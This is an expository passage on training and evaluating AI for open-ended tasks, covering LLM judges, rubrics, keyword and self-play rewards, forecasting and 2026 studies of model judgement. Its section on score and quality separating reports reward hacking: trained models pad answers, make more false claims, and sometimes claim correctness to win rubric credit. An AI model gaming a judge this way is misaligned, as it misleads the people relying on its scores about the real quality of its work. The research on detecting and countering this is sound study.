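Model judges are much cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement varies with the task and with the expertise of the people the judges are compared with. Model judges also have biases. Their choice between two answers can depend on which one they read first, and they tend to favour their own text and text that resembles what is familiar to them.

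A model judge's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters. Another study found that several small judges from different model families can agree with people more closely than one large judge does, presumably because their biases partly cancel out.

A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, but the judge can still get them wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared possible judges with a panel of three stronger models. On individual criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time in both fields.

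The researchers then trained models against each of these two judges and collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a compound criterion, like the lenient judge in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it had matched too loosely, for example by accepting an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges.

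### Written principles

A single rubric can also apply to every prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that guides training with a fixed set of written principles. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, likewise treats Constitutional AI as an early step from unstated standards to explicit ones. A company's constitution or model specification, which sets out how its models should behave, works as a rubric whenever a judge grades answers against it.

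General principles leave more to the judge than specific criteria do. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for all prompts, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it left out what particular questions required. A principle of fairness, or a company's target for political neutrality, does not settle how much space an answer about the high street should give the shopkeepers, so the judge has to decide that with whatever leanings it has.

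*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew its principles from people's comments instead. The researchers used a dataset in which more than 7,000 people had explained, in a paragraph or so, what they thought of a model's answer. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements, such as "readable code: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if every other person who commented on the same answer had raised something similar, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million.

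The drop suggests that two people who like the same answer often give different reasons. It doesn't measure disagreement, because the filter was deliberately strict and people often leave out points they would agree with. A reward model trained on the remaining principles lets its user choose which one to score. A council could use it to score an answer's clarity and completeness separately, but would still have to decide how much each score should count.

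### Reference answers and multiple choice

A judge can compare an answer with a good example, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' runs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, removed the judge from training altogether. For each prompt, a language model picks out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each point. During training, a program then scores each key point like this:

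score = length of the longest common sequence of keywords / number of keywords in the longer list

The common sequence contains the keywords that appear in both texts in the same order. If the reference mentions air quality, footfall and deliveries, and the answer mentions footfall, air quality and deliveries, the longest common sequence has two keywords and the score is 2/3. The content reward is the average score over all key points. When there are several references, the program uses the best match for each point. A second reward comes from short programs that check style, such as length and formatting, and the total reward is the average of the two.

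A 7-billion-parameter model trained with keyword checks on 10,000 prompts averaged 39.8 over five tests of open-ended instructions, compared with 37.3 when trained against a reward model and 37.2 against a rubric judge. The checks took hardly any computation. But keywords capture meaning only crudely. "Footfall fell after the closure" and "it is a myth that footfall fell after the closure" contain the same keywords, although they contradict each other. And if the reference answer argues for closing the street, the key points will mostly be arguments for closing it.

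Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one answer marked as better and one as worse. The model had to reason about which was better and pick A or B, and a program gave it 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. Across seven tests of open-ended work, this beat ordinary training with a reward model by an average of 3.29 points for one model and 2.6 for another.

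Training only on multiple-choice questions made the models' responses far shorter, which is unsurprising because the task requires only a letter. Adding a small amount of reward-model training on ordinary prompts fixed this.

The program checks answers exactly, but the answer key is a record of somebody's preferences. If 60% of graders preferred the answer that recommends closing the high street, that answer is marked as correct in the key, and a model that learned the key perfectly would choose closure every time. A reward model fitted to the individual votes could at least learn that the vote was close.

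### Tasks with an answer built in

A program can check an answer exactly if it chose the answer itself. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train models on open-ended tasks with a version of the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. Several copies of a model receive the same task, such as summarising a report. The program picks one copy at random to be the spy and gives it a version of the report with important passages missing. Each copy writes a summary, reads the others' summaries and votes on who the spy is.

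The program knows who the spy is, so it can give each voter 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. Let s be the number of votes for the spy, v_j the number for another player j, and v̄ the average number for the N players who are not the spy. If the two constants in the formula are set to 1, the rewards are:

spy: −(s − v̄)

player j: (s − v̄)/N − (v_j − v̄)

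Suppose that, among five players, the spy gets three votes and one innocent player gets two. The innocent players average 0.5 votes each, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The innocent player with two votes gets 0.625 − 1.5, or about −0.88, and the other three each get 0.625 + 0.5, or about +1.13. The rewards add up to zero. A writer scores well when the summary doesn't seem to be based on an incomplete report.

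An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached win rates of 75.4% in summarising and 77.3% in creative writing, while earlier self-play methods produced only small gains. The model also improved by about 6% on mathematics, where the players wrote and solved problems.

The exact check applies only to the votes, though. The writers' rewards depend on other copies' opinions of their work, which is a kind of model judging, although the voters at least have a reason to identify the spy correctly. If every copy misses the same flaw, no votes will count against it, and a summary that repeats a false statement from the report won't look suspicious.

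For the high street, the players could all receive the results of a public consultation, but the spy's copy would leave out the shopkeepers' objections. An answer that ignored the objections would then attract votes against it. This rewards covering the evidence without requiring anyone to choose a verdict, as long as the consultation included everyone who mattered. The players might also vote against an unusual recommendation just because it stands out.

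### Judges fitted to expert verdicts

Experts cannot mark millions of answers, but a model can learn to predict the marks they would give. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained to predict experts' ratings of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI strategy. The judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities, is its rating. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so a near miss is penalised only slightly.

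Training on a few hundred ratings closed about half of the gap in ranking error between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that experts considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally poor critiques written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

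The untrained judge may have been responding to fluent or confident prose. But other judge models had helped choose the dataset's model-written critiques, and this favoured critiques that judges tend to overrate. The trained judge still showed an improvement when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it had learned more than the original phrasing. The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a writing model, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when somebody does.

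Academic journals' decisions already provide far more expert verdicts. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They reduced each published article to a pitch containing only its research question and theory, and trained models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. In management, they trained on 4,479 pitches and tested on 120 (30 from each tier).

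| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best trained model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading models of March 2026 | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

In the other seven fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were also more accurate when they were more confident, so an editor could leave the clear cases to them and read the rest. In management, training a model to reason before answering, which works well with RLVR, did worse than training directly on the tiers.

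The case for using journals' decisions is that single reviewers are unreliable. In an analysis of 48 studies of peer review that Gong and colleagues cite, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thousands of decisions can still contain a pattern, but any prejudice that most reviewers share will remain, as it does with a majority of graders.

The models also had an advantage over the editors they beat. They had seen thousands of examples of exactly what the test measured, while the editors were judging how good an idea seemed. The majority vote rested on only about three expert ratings per pitch. A model could do well by learning which topics prestigious journals tend to publish, and Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy, not a measure of true quality. The result is good evidence that models can learn a profession's tastes from its records,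 but much weaker evidence that they can tell which research is worth doing.

A model judge trained on planning committees' decisions would probably be good at predicting whether a committee would approve closing the high street. If most of those committees had put traffic flow ahead of clean air, the model's judgments would do the same.

### Waiting for the outcome

For some questions, the answer arrives if the developers wait. A forecaster gives an event a probability p, and the outcome o is later 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error:

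B = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a developer can use 1 minus the score as the reward. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast or on how persuasively the forecast is explained.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, however. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 90% will beat one who says 70% whenever the event happens. The more accurate forecaster wins only on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better). Training therefore needs many questions. Developers can avoid some of the wait for outcomes by using events that took place after the model's training data ends, provided its search tools do not reveal what happened.

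*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so the useful test is to give people and machines the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has done this regularly since 2024, comparing a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where zero would mean that the two teams performed equally well.

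| Period | Bots' score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. The questions are practical. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

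Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that a bot was leading the summer contest and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI system had won the cup.

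The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the latest models' forecasts with ones that people made in July 2024, mostly alone and with few updates. This is a fair criticism of that benchmark, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where people and bots forecast the same new questions.

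These results show that outcomes can measure forecasting skill, but not that training on outcomes produced it. Many bots are general-purpose models connected to a news search. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists Metaculus's own entries, each named after a Gemini or Claude model and a news service. Foresight-V4, a small model built for forecasting that runs on a single graphics processor, may be an exception. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) puts it alongside much larger models and human superforecasters, though Lightning Rod sells the model.

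A model trained on outcomes could give the council a good estimate of how much the shops would sell in the year after the closure and how much cleaner the air would be, but no later event will show whether the cleaner air was worth the lost sales.

### When the score and the quality separate

Except for forecasting and the keyword checks, these methods mostly depend on a model's opinion at some point. The main objection to them is that, with heavy training, a model will learn to give answers that look better to the judge but aren't better. Gao and colleagues' curves, described earlier, showed this with reward models, and several experiments in 2026 found it with rubrics.

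Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the reward from the stronger panel levelled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited at each stage of training, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, the model's score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

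*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the stronger judges are just stricter. A fixed bias makes a judge's scores always too high or always too low, but it cannot make one judge's scores fall during training while another's rise.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of models compare the medical model's answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

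The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way in which it could be wrong or bloated. After training, answers became longer and made more false claims. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations, where coverage rose by 5 points and appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level.

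Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that a weak judge ranked a model's writing above that of expert human writers. Training a model to score well with such a judge would raise its score while moving its writing further from the experts'.

All of these studies rely on other models to judge the answers' actual quality, and most of the trained models were small. But the judge models came from different companies and mostly agreed on the direction of the effect. The evidence supports the objection well for long training against a fixed rubric.

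Researchers have responded mainly by making judges and rubrics harder to exploit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned high scores by claiming to be correct, and prevents this by having the judge quote the text that satisfies each criterion. Li, Jin and colleagues learned their rubrics from examples of expert writing, and the experts then ranked above the model again. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and fixes defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list.

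Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, so developers can use it as a warning without needing an outside judge.

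Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, went furthest in changing the target. They first reproduced the problem by training a small model to write fiction with a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Absolute scores also can't distinguish between answers that all earn full marks. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers did so on 41% of prompts, so the rubric gave GRPO no training signal on those prompts.

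In their alternative, a frozen copy of the original model compares each answer with the others in its group on one criterion, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. Every 100 steps they add a criterion, which gets half of the weight, and the earlier criteria split the rest equally. With four criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/6. By the time the model has found a way to exploit one criterion, most of the reward comes from the other criteria.

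The model kept improving beyond 1,000 steps of this training, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is the best answer to the objection so far, because people made the final comparison and the judge was no stronger than the model being trained. The result is less reassuring for medical advice, where readers can be misled as easily as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

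These repairs help when a criterion describes something the developers want but the judge measures it badly. They don't fix a criterion that rewards recommending closure of the high street, because a stronger judge would only apply it more reliably.

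## How well models judge where no program can check them, and whether training is the cause

A model judge, or an assistant that assesses a user's argument or business plan, is only useful if it can tell good work from bad without being given the answer. Several groups measured this ability in 2026, using people's judgements as the standard. They mostly found that models judged less well than human experts, while the same models were improving quickly on work that a program can check. Many people blame this difference on training that rewards checkable answers. Controlled experiments support part of that explanation, but they used small models and did not test judgement itself.

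### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, is best known for its chart of time horizons. People attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take gives each task a length. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The usual method assumes that the chance of success depends on task length like this:

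P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 0.9, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete about 87% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 32-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with log H as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty.

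METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, and later estimates put the more recent trend at about four. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

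The newest models are reportedly borderline at designing evaluations, which is compatible with a count of zero useful designs. If a design has to score 7 out of 10 to be useful, a model whose designs improve from 2 to 6 has gone from hopeless to borderline without producing a useful one. A small sample can also miss occasional successes. If the staff had judged 20 designs, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. It is also hard to know how demanding the standard was without knowing how many designs from capable human outsiders would have passed.

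The speed of improvement on long tasks is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

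Automatic scoring can also miss part of what makes work useful. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers the work of early-2025 AI agents on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. So part of the gap between checkable work and judgement can appear within a single programming task.

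### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, usually several for the same question. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about how well a technique would work. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

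The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its true rate could be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 70%.Selecting the highest of several scores also tends to overstate a model's accuracy. If ten models guessed on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 58%. TASTE gives fairly good evidence that models did worse than the researchers, but very little about which model was best.

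Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. This makes it less likely that Fable 5's 60% was the start of a rapid improvement. The differences between the models are about as large as the margins of error, so the results don't show that models got worse.

The 77% for people is also an estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues took the score from one randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal had scored higher. This let them include pairs of proposals even when no other researcher had scored both. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

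Errors in the labels can explain only a little of the gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researcher who supplied the label and the researcher who checks it each pick that proposal with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q = 0.87. A model that matches 60% of such labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time, still far below the researchers' 87%. The gap would be smaller if the researchers shared some mistakes, because their agreement would then overstate their accuracy.

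The filtering matters more for interpreting the result. Baig and colleagues kept the cases that researchers found clearest because they wanted reliable labels. Researchers agreed much less on the many pairs left out, and a model may do about as well on those as an individual researcher. TASTE therefore measures whether models can identify differences that are obvious to most experts, not whether models or experts would be better at the difficult choices that research groups probably argue about most.

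### Rating philosophical arguments

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and nobody can practically verify the answer. The main test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), counts for 60% of the index. It has 560 short texts that each defend a position, on topics such as decision theory, philosophy and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Models rate the arguments, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of experts.

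Experts can rate arguments without having to say which position is right. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results, the experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including how central it was to the position, how strong and how correct. An objection can be correct but unimportant, such as one that points out a wrong date in a case for closing a high street to cars. A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Rating every argument one point too high therefore doesn't affect the score, but giving the highest ratings to arguments the experts thought weak lowers it a lot.

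The experts' ratings contain some noise, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The other two tests, each worth 20%, have a ceiling of about 100. One checks whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. The other, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to reason when somebody has accurately predicted the model's behaviour. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore:

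0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, for Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index. This result is much more precise than TASTE's, and the score is too far below the ceiling for sampling error to explain the gap. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

The two measures rank models differently. Opus 5 led the index, ahead of Fable 5, but performed near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 led. Judging arguments and choosing research proposals may be separate skills. But TASTE's margins of error are wide enough that two equally skilled models could easily have finished in either order.

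Fable 5 also answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so a task is not hard for models just because its subject is abstract or philosophical. DTBench questions have definite answers. Models do much worse on LMCA, where they have to judge both whether an argument is valid and how much it matters.

A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 arguments, more than half of LMCA, have only one. On those arguments, a model's score depends on how closely it matches one person. Cooper and colleagues checked the ratings on about 50 arguments. Four to six people rated each one independently, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. On arguments with several ratings, people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. This makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect one researcher's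 personal taste, although the raters may have had similar training and outlooks.

METR's November finding about philosophical arguments may not be separate evidence. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If the November finding came from the same dataset, it relies on the same raters.

### Poor judgement or different judgement

A low score on LMCA or TASTE shows that a model disagrees with particular experts. The model may have missed something they noticed, which is clearly a lack of skill, or it may have noticed the same things and weighed them differently, which may not be.

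Baig and colleagues found some evidence of the second. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it. Experienced researchers apparently gave more weight to something else, perhaps whether the work was worth doing at all. On 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

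A score reliably below chance would also suggest that a model judges differently from researchers. A model that cannot tell proposals apart will get about half of the pairs right, so one that gets only 30% right must be telling them apart and usually picking the ones that researchers reject. With 92 pairs, though, a score has to be below about 40% for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

In the experiment described earlier from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a small model became a much better judge after training on only a few hundred expert ratings. It probably learned which of the features it already recognised mattered to the raters, since it can't have learned much philosophy from so few examples. But before training, the model had also given high marks to critiques that experts considered nearly worthless, which is hard to see as a reasonable difference in priorities.

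Designing evaluations for METR is different again, because the people who judged the designs would also have used them. An evaluation that METR's staff can't use has failed at its purpose, even if other researchers would find it interesting. The result is therefore harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but the model also needed to know what METR already had and what it lacked.

Later outcomes would be the best evidence of whether models judge worse than experts or only differently. Researchers could carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful results, though they would still have to agree on what was useful. Nobody has done this for TASTE, and it would be very expensive. Forecasting is the nearest case with a clear outcome, and the best bots have roughly matched professionals at it (see the previous section), so models can weigh incomplete evidence well on at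 least one kind of question. The results on LMCA and TASTE are best read as showing that models fail to match what experts in those fields agree on, and the experts are probably right more often than the models.

### What happens when only the training changes

To find out whether training on checkable answers causes the gap, researchers need to change only the training. Comparing ordinary RLVR and RLHF models doesn't do this, since they usually differ in both the questions they were trained on and how their answers were rewarded.

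Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in each run. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given a reference answer.

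They then tested the models on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation. For conversation they used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which another model judges the answers.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
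| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training with a reward model nearly matched maths training with a verifier on MATH-500 and HumanEval, and fell a little behind on AIME, the hardest maths test. The kind of training made a large difference on open-ended conversation, which AlpacaEval 2 tests. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 12.7 points there when the prompts came from many subjects, but only 4.4 when they were maths problems, because correctness is almost the only reason to prefer one maths answer to another.

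Training on more checkable data did not close the gap in scores. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after maths training with a verifier and 63.6% after chat training with a reward model.

Verifier training still raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to about 30%. A pretrained model often fails to answer requests properly at all, and almost any reward for answering will probably fix some of that. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts brought it to 34.8%, about the same level. The score then rose to 46.4% with 3,000 prompts and 61.2% with 5,000, while accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed after the first thousand. (Larger sets of prompts also meant more training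 steps, so the extra prompts may not deserve all the credit.)

The order of training also had some effect. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on maths with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Further training with a verifier on questions from many subjects hardly changed either score. So verifier training can make open-ended answers somewhat worse, but in this experiment it mostly just didn't improve them.

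The conversation tests score answers by a model judge's preferences, and the reward model was also trained on preferences, so the training and the tests rewarded similar things. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still scored higher, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. Answering a chat request well is also very different from soundly assessing a research plan, so higher scores on these tests don't mean that the model would do better on LMCA or TASTE.

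The maths gains also need explaining, since the reward model had no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. The training may also have brought out ability the model already had, as random rewards did in the earlier experiment with a different Qwen model. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because the share of MATH-500 problems answered with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. The trained models also beat the base model on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 at every number of attempts up to 32.

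These results came from 60 training steps of 1,024 answers each, or about 61,000 answers in all, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The experiment shows what the early part of reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model, but developers train leading models for much longer.

### Transfer to unfamiliar subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which started from models that could already follow instructions, found much weaker transfer. The study compared 18 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 16 tests before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others.

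Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, and the average gain would have been a slight loss without two programming models from the same series. One of them gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the other, a larger version, gained about 25 points in both. The 18 models also differed in their training methods, so this part of the study can't isolate the effect of the subject matter.

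In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or a set of other subjects. The maths-trained model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 elsewhere. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but the maths-trained and programming-trained models both did worse on questions about medicine, law and finance. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects grew during training and then levelled off. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

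The medical, legal and financial questions still had answer keys, so *Breaking Barriers* tests transfer from one kind of checkable question to another and gives little direct evidence about questions that require expert judgement. Training on the mixed set of other subjects made the small model worse at these tests too, so an answer key was not enough to produce an improvement there either.

Some of the scores were also too low to be a good measure of knowledge. One finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%, when guessing would score about 33%. The model was probably failing to answer in the form the test required, which is a weakness, but a different one from bad medical reasoning.

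The two studies are consistent if reinforcement learning has broad effects early on and narrower ones later. Yin and colleagues trained a raw pretrained model for 60 steps, when it still had to learn to finish an answer and follow a line of reasoning. These skills help with almost every task. Hu and colleagues started from models that already had them. Neither study tested this explanation, but the widening gap during Hu and colleagues' training supports it.

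### Other explanations for the gap

The experiments make it plausible that training contributes to the gap, mainly by making models better at what developers reward. They don't show that RLVR damages judgement in leading models, which are far larger and go through several other kinds of training. Several other causes could produce the same results.

**Pretraining data.** The text that models learn from may rarely show good judgement being exercised. Published research mostly leaves out the proposals a group dropped and the conversations explaining why. Mathematics and programming text more often includes the working. If this is the main cause, training models on records of such conversations should improve their judgement even without reinforcement learning. The small judge improved rapidly from a few hundred ratings, which suggests that models lack examples of what experts want more than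 they lack background knowledge.

**Developers' priorities.** Companies may have worked less on judgement because coding assistants sell well, or because a higher score on a maths test is easier to announce. This explanation is hard to separate from verifiability, since a task that is easy to check is also easy to improve, as Wei's verifier's law would predict, and easy to advertise. Yin and colleagues' model became much better at conversation after training on only 5,000 chat prompts, so some weaknesses may persist mostly because nobody has tried very hard to fix them. But collecting thousands of expert ratings of research proposals would cost much more than collecting chat prompts, and the ratings would be noisier.

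**Missing context.** METR's staff know which evaluations they have already tried, and a safety researcher may know that a similar proposal failed last year. A model that sees only the written task knows neither. Missing information can also hold models back on work that is fairly easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Engineers can test such code, so the low success rate is probably not due only to difficulty of checking. The code may depend on details of OpenAI's own systems that the agents didn't know. Missing context explains less of the gap on LMCA, because the two texts and the rubric should contain everything a model needs to assess an argument.

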